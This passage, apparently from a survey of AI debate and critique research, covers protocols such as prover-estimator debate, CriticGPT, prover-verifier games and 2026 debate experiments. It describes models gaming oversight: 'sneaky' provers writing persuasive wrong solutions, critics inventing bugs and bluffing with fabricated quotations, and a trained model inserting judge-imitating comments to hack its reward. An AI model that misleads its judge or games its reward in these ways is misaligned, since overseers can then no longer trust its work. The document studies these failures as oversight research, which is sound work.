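Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the version with varying answers by asking whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice plans to exclude studies with clearly flawed methods. She excludes one study and predicts that 75 percent of people would agree that its methods are clearly flawed. If Bob disputes this, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75 percent.

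The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. Alice's reasoning must have a complete written form that careful people could check, even if it would take them far too long. Both debaters must be able to predict human judgments very accurately, since people judge only one of the steps. The proof also treats human judgment as the standard of truth, so a mistake that most people make counts as correct.

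When human answers vary, small errors in many judgments must not add up to a large change in the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number K: if the probability of every human answer shifts by one percentage point, the probability of the final answer may shift by at most K points. The number of human judgments required grows with K². A conclusion that holds only if all 100 steps pass can have a K of about 100, so K² is 10,000, and judging every step once would take fewer judgments. Even when K is 1, the constants in their published protocol require millions of judgments on the disputed step. Such generous constants are acceptable in a proof, but they show that a fixed number of judgments can still be large.

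Writing everything down also gives up much of debate's appeal, because a model that proposes a large change to a program would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, even though most of it would never be disputed. Some systems may also do useful calculations that cannot be written down briefly enough for people to check. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) seeks a similar reduction in work without an opponent, using a single model that relies on an outside source of judgments.

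### Asking for probabilities instead of errors

Another protocol keeps the short, branching debates but changes Bob's job. In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, introduced, Bob never has to say which step is wrong. He only has to say how likely each one is to be true:

1. Alice answers a question, and Bob estimates the probability that the claim in question is true.
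2. Alice breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 on that subclaim until it is small enough for a person to judge.

In each round, Alice gains points if Bob's new estimates contradict his previous one in the direction she predicted. In the last round, a human judgment replaces his estimates. Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and later rounds count for more, so he can't profit by starting with a lie and correcting it near the end.

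In the example with 100 steps, suppose for simplicity that Alice presents them all at once. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 99 percent chance of being true. For 99 of the steps, he is off by one percentage point. Alice can win a lot only by picking the false step, and she doesn't know which one it is either. Her ignorance used to help her because Bob had to find the flaw, but now she has to find a flaw in Bob's estimates.

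Bob could abuse this rule by casting slight doubt on every step of a sound argument. The protocol therefore protects an honest Alice only if her argument is stable, meaning small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose that 80 of 120 studies support it. At least 20 of those 80, or one in four, would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If each study has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is therefore at most four times that, or 4 percent, however the errors are related. This factor of four is the argument's stability parameter, ρ.

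A proof in which all 100 steps must hold has a ρ of 100. If each step has a 1 percent chance of being wrong and the errors never coincide, the proof is certain to fail. Prover-estimator debate rejects such proofs even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking mathematical claims with software and using debate only for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

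### What the proof guarantees

The theorem guarantees that Alice can earn an average of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ points, whatever Bob does, if she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable. Here d is the number of levels of subclaims. If she is right only some of the time, Bob has a strategy that limits her average to that fraction of 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, plus a small error, η. This limit doesn't depend on stability, so an honest Alice may lose because her argument is unstable, but a dishonest Alice can't use an unstable argument to win on average.

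With a ρ of 4 and three levels, an Alice who is always right earns at least 1/256 of a point on average, while an Alice who is right 80 percent of the time can be held to 0.8/256 plus η. The difference is about 0.0008 of a point, so η must be smaller than that for training to favour the better Alice. The bound on Bob's work grows with 1/η², which is then more than a million. It also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round, so there can be only a few. These factors could be very large in practice, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's. The 1/η² factor also grows with the length of the question, because longer questions need more levels of subclaims and therefore a smaller η.

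The proof also doesn't show how to train Bob. It constructs him using a procedure that requires the true answers at every step, and developers don't have those answers. A good enough Bob exists, but ordinary training might not find him. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he has always adapted to her latest strategy. Their guarantee also applies only to average scores, so a judge can still reward the wrong side in a particular debate.

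The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the error, and the revised version appeared in July 2026.

### Knowledge that does not come from calculation

The theory of debate usually treats an AI's advantage over its judge as a matter of computing power. Lechner and colleagues think this is probably wrong. They cite a quantum version of the extended Church-Turing thesis, a widely held hypothesis that a standard model of a computer can efficiently simulate any computer that could physically exist. If the thesis is true, no AI system, however capable, is likely to solve the hardest cases of problems in NP, let alone PSPACE.

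Some systems do appear to solve such problems. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins, which is extremely hard in its general form. Lechner and colleagues suggest that it succeeds because it has learned something about the proteins that occur in nature. They argue that theories of debate should therefore focus on what models learn, including how they learn to debate.

Barnes and Christiano had made a similar distinction in 2020. They thought that people and models know things either through step-by-step reasoning or by generalising from data, and that debate can check only the first kind of knowledge. For example, a physicist may distrust an approach because it resembles others that turned out badly. The resemblance can be good evidence, but the physicist has no chain of steps to show the judge. Doubly-efficient debate can use some learned facts, because its outside source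 of judgments can include search results and measurements as well as people's opinions, but it can't use a well-founded hunch. Barnes and Christiano suggested studying when people can trust what models have learned from data, instead of trying to verify each conclusion by debate.

### What would have to be true in practice

Developers could use debate as part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to a 2025 sketch of such a case, which Irving co-wrote. The case requires a form of debate in which obfuscated arguments don't win, and for this the sketch relied on a new protocol that needed a stability assumption. It also requires that human judgments, or a model's imitation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the kinds of questions judges will face. Theory can't establish the second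 condition, and it can only show what would follow if real arguments were stable.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also identify two gaps in their own protocol. People may make systematic errors, which more debate would not correct, and debaters may hide information through their choice of subclaims. The researchers say the full safety case has many more gaps to fill.

How urgent this problem is depends on how capable the systems are. In the comments where he called decomposition premature for GPT-3, Christiano wrote that debate and amplification were unlikely to keep working indefinitely without major new ideas, largely because of obfuscated arguments. But he saw little sign that such arguments were a practical problem for aligning modestly superhuman systems. An OpenAI researcher in the same discussion also doubted that they would soon be a big obstacle to the work he cared about most, using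 AI to help with alignment research. He added that language models had not yet been good enough to do much more than write critiques, so the problem had had few chances to appear in practice.

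## Models trained to find flaws in answers

In the simplest kind of debate, one model answers a question, a second model, called a critic, points out a flaw, and a person decides whether the flaw is real. This relies on flaws usually being easier to confirm than to find. The debate ends there, so nobody replies to the critic, and the person has to notice when a criticism is wrong.

### Critiques of summaries

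In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI language models to criticise summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a text. In one example, a narrator describes a quiet king who does every job himself, and ends by thanking "Minecraft Steve". The summary of the setting places the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique points out that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game.

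The researchers collected their training data in rounds:

1. Labellers wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries about some 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. A model learned to imitate the summaries.
2. The model wrote new summaries. Labellers decided whether each had a flaw, described the flaw and wrote an improved version.
3. A model trained on all of this wrote critiques, and labellers judged whether each one was valid and helpful.

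The final model learned all these tasks together by imitating the labellers, without reinforcement learning. The same model therefore wrote summaries and criticised them.

In the main test, labellers listed every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model. Those who saw critiques found about 50 percent more flaws. They found at least one flaw in 78 percent of the model's own summaries, compared with 54 percent for labellers who worked alone. They also rated those summaries lower, at an average of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6 from labellers who worked alone.

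Labellers might have listed more complaints with help only because they accepted bad ones. To check this, the researchers had people write misleading summaries and record the flaw they had deliberately put in each one. Labellers found that flaw 45 percent of the time with help and 27 percent without. The researchers judged 71 percent of the complaints made with help to be valid, and 73 percent of those made without it, so the extra complaints were about as sound as the others. Most of the extra flaws that labellers found across all the summaries were minor, though.

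The task was also fairly easy, since labellers could judge a summary without help in about ten minutes or less. Saunders and colleagues call their results a proof of concept, because help matters most on tasks where people find answers hard to judge.

### Recognising a flaw and stating it

A model may be able to detect that an answer is bad without explaining why. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to the same question, then chose between them in two ways. The first method kept the answer that the model rated less likely to have a flaw. The second had the model criticise both answers and kept the one whose critique a person judged less serious. If the first method picks better answers, the model has information that its critiques leave out.

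On summaries, the first method picked better answers than critiques did, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. The gap was similar on logic puzzles, but critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension. Some of the gap on summaries may be unrelated to hidden knowledge of flaws. For example, a model might not know what is wrong with a summary but recognise the style of a labeller who often writes poor ones.

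In *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but were also better at criticising summaries. Critique-writing improved more with scale than summary-writing did. If that trend continued, critics would keep up with the models they check. The researchers saw no strong reason to expect the trend in general, and did not know whether it would hold under reinforcement learning.

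### Critics trained on deliberately broken code

Two years later, OpenAI applied reinforcement learning to a critic for computer code, called CriticGPT. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe how they trained it from a GPT-4 model:

1. A contractor edits a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT wrote, and describes the bug as a code reviewer would. The contractor also checks that an existing critic misses it at least once in three attempts.
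2. Critics write several critiques of the broken code, and the contractor rates them, knowing where the bug is.
3. The critic trains by RLHF, with a reward model that learned from these ratings.

Inserting bugs gives raters something definite to check. Without a known bug, raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. They could also struggle to verify an obscure claim or notice what a critique had missed. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse in automated tests.

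McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on both inserted bugs and natural ones, which ChatGPT had made itself.

| | Inserted bugs | Natural bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Where they came from | Contractors added them to ChatGPT's code | ChatGPT made them and a person caught them |
| How hard they were | More severe and harder to find | Milder and easier to find |
| How often contractors preferred the model's critique to a person's | More than 80% | 63% |

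The human critiques came from contractors who reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code and could run it. CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT still caught far more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. The contractors wrote fewer comments than the models and sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved. McAleese and colleagues thought some people could surely beat the models, but these contractors were typical of those who supplied OpenAI's training data.

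The natural bugs are a more realistic test, but a person had already caught every one of them, so they exclude the bugs people miss, which are the most worrying. The inserted bugs have a different weakness, because CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that contractors rarely inserted.

The researchers also trained classifiers to detect tampering in code without explaining their answers. In the 10 percent of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54 percent of the time. On summaries, by contrast, the model's unexplained judgments had contained information missing from its critiques.

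### Missed bugs and invented bugs

In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a directory called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT found a security hole in this check, which would also accept files in a directory with a similar name, such as "/safedir-private". CriticGPT also flagged that the function opened files only for reading, but exaggerated how serious this was.

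A critic that makes more comments catches more bugs, but it also makes more trivial complaints and invents more bugs. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off with a search that produces 28 candidate critiques, adds a bonus for each comment to the reward model's score, and picks the critique with the highest total. Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 1.0, and another has five comments and a score of 0.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the search picks the shorter critique, by 1.2 to 0.9. With a bonus of 0.3, it picks the longer one, by 1.9 to 1.6. Developers can therefore change the balance without retraining the critic, but McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would produce the best training data.

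When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, they often deleted comments and less often added their own. The edited critiques covered about as many serious problems as CriticGPT's did alone and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than critiques written by people alone.

Invented bugs do more harm when more of the code is sound. Suppose a critic flags 80 percent of faulty programs and 20 percent of sound ones. If half of 1,000 programs are faulty, it correctly flags 400 and wrongly flags 100. If only 20 are faulty, it correctly flags 16 and wrongly flags 196. The second case becomes more typical as models write better code. CriticGPT's main tests used only code with known bugs, so they do not measure how often it would flag sound code.

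Another test came closer to this situation. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a labeller had rated flawless, most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24 percent of these cases, the reviewer decided that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second labeller gave a similarly low rating only 6 percent of the time. The comparison favours CriticGPT, because the 24 percent apparently covers only answers it had flagged. The answers also had no independently known flaws, so a critique that convinced the reviewer would have counted as a success even if it was wrong.

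The critic helped much less when the researchers had an independent check. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming-contest problem and had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed the contest's tests, without running any code. Critiques from an early critic model made no significant difference to their accuracy. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computing power. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce solutions that were hard to tell apart, while the critic had only one attempt at critiquing each solution.

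They also never trained a new code-writing model on labels from people who had a critic's help. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models, but warned that critics could add their own consistent biases to the labels.

### Training a model to write answers that are easy to check

Developers can also make flaws easier to find by changing how the answering model writes. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a small one, the verifier, estimates whether each is correct. In the main experiments, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

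The researchers prompt the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". It has to convince the verifier of correct solutions in the helpful role and of wrong ones in the sneaky role. The researchers compare each solution's verifier score with the average for several solutions to the same problem written in the same role. The table shows the reward for a solution that scores 0.8 above average and for one that scores below average.

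| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 0.8 above average | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Wrong, 0.8 above average | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Correct or wrong, below average | −1 | −1 |

In each round, the researchers train a new verifier on solutions from the original prover and from earlier rounds, then train the prover against it. Wrong solutions that fooled one verifier become training examples, labeled as wrong, for the next. These labels require the right answers, so the researchers use problems with known answers.

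In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. An early sneaky solution correctly gives Shawna's age as 9 but then gives 5 times 9 as 36. A later one multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three, which makes Shawna 15 and her father 75. Its arithmetic is correct, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake.

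For comparison, the researchers trained another prover only to get the right answer. It became the most accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people given 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on less heavily optimised ones. The helpful prover gained only half as much accuracy from training, but people could judge its solutions as well as before it was trained. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a legibility tax.

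Training against a small model also helped people, which is encouraging because they gave no feedback during the training. However, people became worse at judging the sneaky solutions as training went on. That result comes from a pilot study whose design the researchers consider flawed, but it suggests that the method can produce persuasive mistakes as well as clear explanations.

The verifier's size also mattered. Verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power worked similarly. Training was unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

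They also suggested that much of the tax might be avoidable. Their prover had to solve the problem and explain it in the same text. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates the two jobs. One model trains only to find correct answers, and a second, called a translator, turns its rough work into a solution that a weaker model can check. The translator is told to keep the same reasoning and answer. A sneaky translator, which also sees the true answer, writes clear solutions that reach a different answer. The model that solves the problem no longer has to write clearly, but a reader then depends on the translator to report the solver's reasoning accurately.

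### When a critic misleads the judge

A judge can't always tell a false criticism from a true one. For example, if a critic claims that a transit plan counts the same passengers twice, a judge who can't follow the calculations can only accept or ignore the claim. If the critic also shows which trips appear twice, the judge can check them. McAleese and colleagues noted that complex bugs may be spread over many lines of a program and be hard to locate or explain, and they had not studied such bugs.

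Rewarding a critic for changing the judge's mind can teach it to mislead, just as rewarding a model for plausible answers can. Deliberately inserting bugs into the code limits this problem because the rater then knows of at least one real flaw. But the rater may still reward a false claim about another part of the code.

Kirchner and colleagues tested a similar incentive on the answering model by rewarding it only for convincing the verifier. The model often learned to do this with wrong solutions, and the researchers usually stopped each round once fewer than 20 percent of its solutions were correct. Training new verifiers on those solutions generally made them harder to fool. People's accuracy in judging samples did not change significantly across rounds, but this result also came from a flawed pilot study.

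More recent models can still benefit from critics under certain conditions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. Adding a critic helped in three of the pairs, including one in which Claude Opus 4.5 judged the work of Opus 4.6, and a single critique gave most of the benefit of a longer debate. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the work much less often once it had a critic's opinion to rely on.

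These judges were models, so the results don't show how much a current critic would help a person. CriticGPT's scores are also a poor guide to how well a critic would review the work of today's coding agents. Its tests used short pieces of code, and it could not look through a project's other files, where a change that seems correct by itself may break something.

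## What experiments with language-model debates have found

In a full debate, unlike in most of the experiments with critics, the other side can answer an objection. To test whether this helps a judge who knows less than the debaters, researchers use questions with known answers that the judge can't look up, and count how often the judge reaches the right answer.

### The judge alone, consultancy and debate

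Researchers measure how often judges pick the right answer without a debate as well as with one. Suppose the question is why a character in a long story left home, and there are two possible answers. Both debaters have read the story, but the judge hasn't. If judges pick the right answer in 70 percent of debates, that figure alone doesn't show how much the debates helped, because a good guesser might have been right 60 percent of the time without them.

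Researchers also need to know whether the opponent matters, or whether any help would have worked as well. To test this, they compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues unopposed for one answer and the judge can often ask questions. Consultancy stands in for ordinary RLHF, which also has no opponent.

In the usual version of consultancy, researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right half the time. That baseline is easy to beat, because a model normally argues for the answer it would itself give, which may be right more often than that. In open consultancy, the model chooses its own answer. If it is right 70 percent of the time, a judge who always believes it also scores 70 percent, and debate has to do better than that to justify the extra effort.

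The judge in the story example lacks information and could answer as well as the debaters after reading the text. A judge can also lack ability, as when everyone sees the same mathematics problem but only the debaters can solve it. Supervising very capable systems will involve large gaps in ability. Many early experiments instead used gaps in information because they are easier to create; researchers only have to hide a text.

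Most experiments use existing models prompted to argue for a side. Irving and colleagues had proposed training models to win debates, which could make them better at exposing lies or better at telling them. Experiments with prompted debaters can test whether a debate helps a judge, but not how thousands of rounds of reward for winning would change the debaters.

### Hidden stories, 2022 to 2024

In the first tests, people argued both sides. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people argue, in one or two turns, over the answers to hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts. The arguments did not make judges significantly more accurate. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't read. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did.

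Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) then ran the same kind of test with language models. Debates between stronger models helped both people and weaker models choose the right answer, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Samuel Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained debaters by self-play on two-choice reading questions, assigning them the wrong answer half the time. This training also improved the judge's accuracy.

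Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to mathematics, programming, logic and questions involving images. Debate helped less when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, and did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. It sometimes lowered accuracy, both when the judge was much weaker than the debaters and when the judge and debaters were the same model.

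The results of these studies probably differ largely because the judges had access to different information. A debater who quotes the decisive sentence of a story the judge cannot read provides evidence that takes little skill to use. Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that some of the gain came from finding evidence rather than from checking arguments. The debaters' skill also mattered, as Michael's comparison of people with GPT-4 shows. Comparisons with consultancy depended, too, on whether researchers forced the consultant to defend answers it would not have chosen.

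### Code and logic with nothing hidden

Elasky and colleagues' 2026 tests of critics avoided both complications. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed solution, and no model had to defend an answer it thought was wrong. A proposer model wrote a solution, and a critic model said whether it agreed. Both then argued for two rounds, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison, the proposer argued for its solution without a critic.

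The experiments used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 abstract puzzles from the benchmark ARC-AGI-2. Some judges were much weaker than the models they judged. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5 percent of the puzzles unaided, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5 percent. The table shows the change in a score that gives equal weight to accepting right solutions and rejecting wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. It also shows, based on a review of transcripts, how often the judges worked something out for themselves when they reached a correct verdict.

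| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
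| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. For example, if the critic said a program would fail on a certain input, the judge worked through that input. Neither condition held in the other two pairs, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

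The gain depended on whether the critic could check solutions better than the judge it was paired with. Being better at checking than at producing solutions was not enough, since this was true of every model in the study, including those in the two pairs that gained nothing.

Where debate helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. For training, this is more useful than rejecting fewer right solutions, because approving a wrong solution rewards the mistake, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. On the code problems, adding a second consultant who worked independently did not help judges as much as debate did, so the gain was not simply due to more computation.

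Further rounds produced no measurable gain. In the pairs that gained, judges who read only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who read the full debate in 94 to 99 percent of cases. Nobody trained a model on the verdicts, so these results concern only judging. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are enough to suggest a rule but not to establish it. With simpler instructions to the judge, the gain on code fell from 14 points to 7.3 because the consultancy score rose.

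### Judges who start with a mistaken belief

People usually have an opinion on a question already, and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already thinks, could keep the better argument from persuading them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this in five experiments with 507 people recruited online. The experiments covered ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, and about half of the people in each experiment began with a false general belief about their subject.

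One subject was supersonic aircraft. Participants first said whether anyone had built aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two statements about American policy in the 1970s, one true (the government banned supersonic passenger flights) and one false (it funded exploratory research and then gave up). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The copy defending the true statement cited Concorde, which entered service in 1976. The other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Participants then chose again.

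Of the 92 people who judged a debate, 38 (41.3 percent) were right beforehand and 53 (57.6 percent) were right afterwards. This increase is statistically significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.028). Among the 80 people who questioned a single consultant, the number who were right barely changed, from 41 to 39, but the consultant still raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100.

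The result is encouraging but less solid than it looks from the headline figures. The debate group started well below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve than the consultancy group. Its final score of 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing, and chance could explain the difference between the two groups' final scores. The gain came mainly from people who held the false general belief, whose right answers rose from 9 to 20 out of 45. Debate therefore reduced the effect of their bias, but more than half of them still chose the false statement.

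Another 89 people judged a debate and then answered a different question about the same subject. Their final accuracy was 58.43 percent, not significantly above chance. Because this was close to the other debate group's score, Carro and colleagues see it as a sign that what people learned carries over. But their estimate of the difference between the groups ranges from 15 points worse to 13 points better, which is too wide to show whether it does.

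Taking the majority vote of three judges who had read the same debate raised accuracy from 43 to 62.5 percent across 72 groups. Giving more weight to confident judges raised it to 65.3 percent. Both gains were significant. Discussing the debate in small groups afterwards did not improve on the individual judgments.

The results were much less consistent when language models judged the same debates. The table covers models that received no instructions about what to believe. Each model judged up to 200 debates.

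| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes (p = 0.044) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No (p = 0.068) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes (p < 0.01) |

Most of these models already knew the facts, so debate could do little to raise their accuracy and could lower it. Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Gemma, a very small model, was probably too weak to assess the arguments, and its accuracy fell to chance.

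To imitate biased people, the researchers also instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 moved slightly further towards whatever it had been told to believe, and its accuracy with a false belief fell from 13 to 8 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 4 to 20 percent. The researchers had told the models both to keep their assigned outlook and to revise it for good reasons, so these changes may reflect how each model resolved that conflict rather than how it weighed evidence.

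Panels of model judges had a related weakness. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent, because a judge in the minority tended to give in whether or not it was right. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven judges drawn from five models from 58 to 64 percent. Those judges were also assigned different personalities, so the benefit may not come from the mixture of models.

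Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) had earlier compared judges with mainstream and sceptical views on claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Debate helped these judges too, but less than it helped those in the 2026 study. The topics were much more familiar, and people may be harder to persuade about something they have argued over for years, such as vaccines, than about something they have never considered, such as supersonic flight.

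### Letting the debaters change their minds

A debater who must defend an assigned answer can't concede, even after seeing a good objection. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, removed this restriction. Two models with different answers look for the premise or step they disagree on, examine the evidence for it, and may switch to the other's answer. After up to five turns, a weaker model gives its verdict.

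The test used 620 very hard multiple-choice questions that exactly one of two strong models had answered correctly. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were small and old by 2026 standards.

| How the judge reached an answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Alone | 19.6% |
| After a debate | 49.2% |
| After reading two independent consultants | 57.0% |
| After disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

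Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models, judges and question sets, and the difference was significant in eight of them. One of the two answers was always right, so random guessing would have scored 50 percent, and judges who heard debates did no better. The debates didn't help these judges decide which side to believe, which fits the finding that a judge must be able to check the claims it hears.

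The collaborative method improves on debate largely because the models, rather than the judge, settle the answer. The two models reached agreement in at least 96 percent of cases, and the judge then accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. Most errors therefore occurred when the model that started with the right answer gave it up. The stronger model in each pair was right on 64.6 percent of these questions by itself, so a supervisor who knew which model was stronger would have done slightly better by accepting its answers.

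Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honestly looking for the answer. If the models shared a mistake or wanted to mislead the supervisor, their agreement would be little evidence that their answer was right. Jiang and colleagues also tried stronger judges with one pair of models, and debate then beat collaboration by about three points. Like Elasky's and Carro's studies, this one concerns judging and involved no training.

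### Training debaters against a weaker judge

The strongest evidence on training comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which is RLHF with a model in place of the human judge. RLAIF's main weakness is reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

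They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics:

1. The model, playing Alice, writes a solution.
2. The same model, playing Bob, writes a short critique of it.
3. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and gives eight separate verdicts on whether Alice's final answer is right.
4. Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob gets the rest. If six of the eight favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

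The model learned from both roles, while the judge never changed. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

In training without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She began to insert comments that imitated the judge, and by 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of her solutions contained them. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

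With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without him and 77.3 percent for a model trained directly on correct answers. The two-point gain is modest, but accuracy then stayed near its peak, which matters more. Researchers could have stopped the training without Bob when accuracy peaked, but identifying that point requires the correct answers, which nobody has for the tasks that debate is meant for.

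In early runs, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won nearly every debate, because the judge favoured length. A limit of 50 to 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding it, stopped Bob from winning through length but left him less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic trained this way will learn to exploit the judge unless developers add such restrictions. Two simpler remedies without a critic failed. Showing the judge two solutions at once led to faster reward hacking, and making Alice write numbered steps lowered her accuracy.

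The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words. The weakened judge often believed Bob's bluffs, such as invented quotations from Alice's solution, and ruled for him. Letting Alice reply made the verdicts more reliable and brought her accuracy close to the level she had reached with the normal judge and no reply. Further rounds can therefore help in training when the judge is weak, though they made no difference with the normal judge here or with the judges that Elasky and colleagues tested.

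Other training results from 2026 are less favourable. Wells and colleagues also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues report that the solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. They suggest that the problems were too easy, since the model could solve most of them before training. Gould, Martin and colleagues imitated training by generating several speeches and keeping the best. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little.

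Mathematics is also less suited to debate than it seems, because a flawed solution can still reach the right answer, as the fraction problem showed. The judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right. Finding a bad step didn't show whether the answer was wrong, so the judge might still have to solve the problem. In tasks without definite answers, such as open-ended research, it is harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one because nothing can be calculated.

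### Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie

Irving and colleagues' central claim is about lying, but most experiments study debaters assigned to defend wrong answers. This isn't the same as lying, because a debater may believe a wrong answer or disbelieve a right one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tried to separate lying from error by using 145 questions of opinion, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked four models for their views repeatedly and in different words, kept the questions on which the answers were stable, and had the models argue both for and against what they believed.

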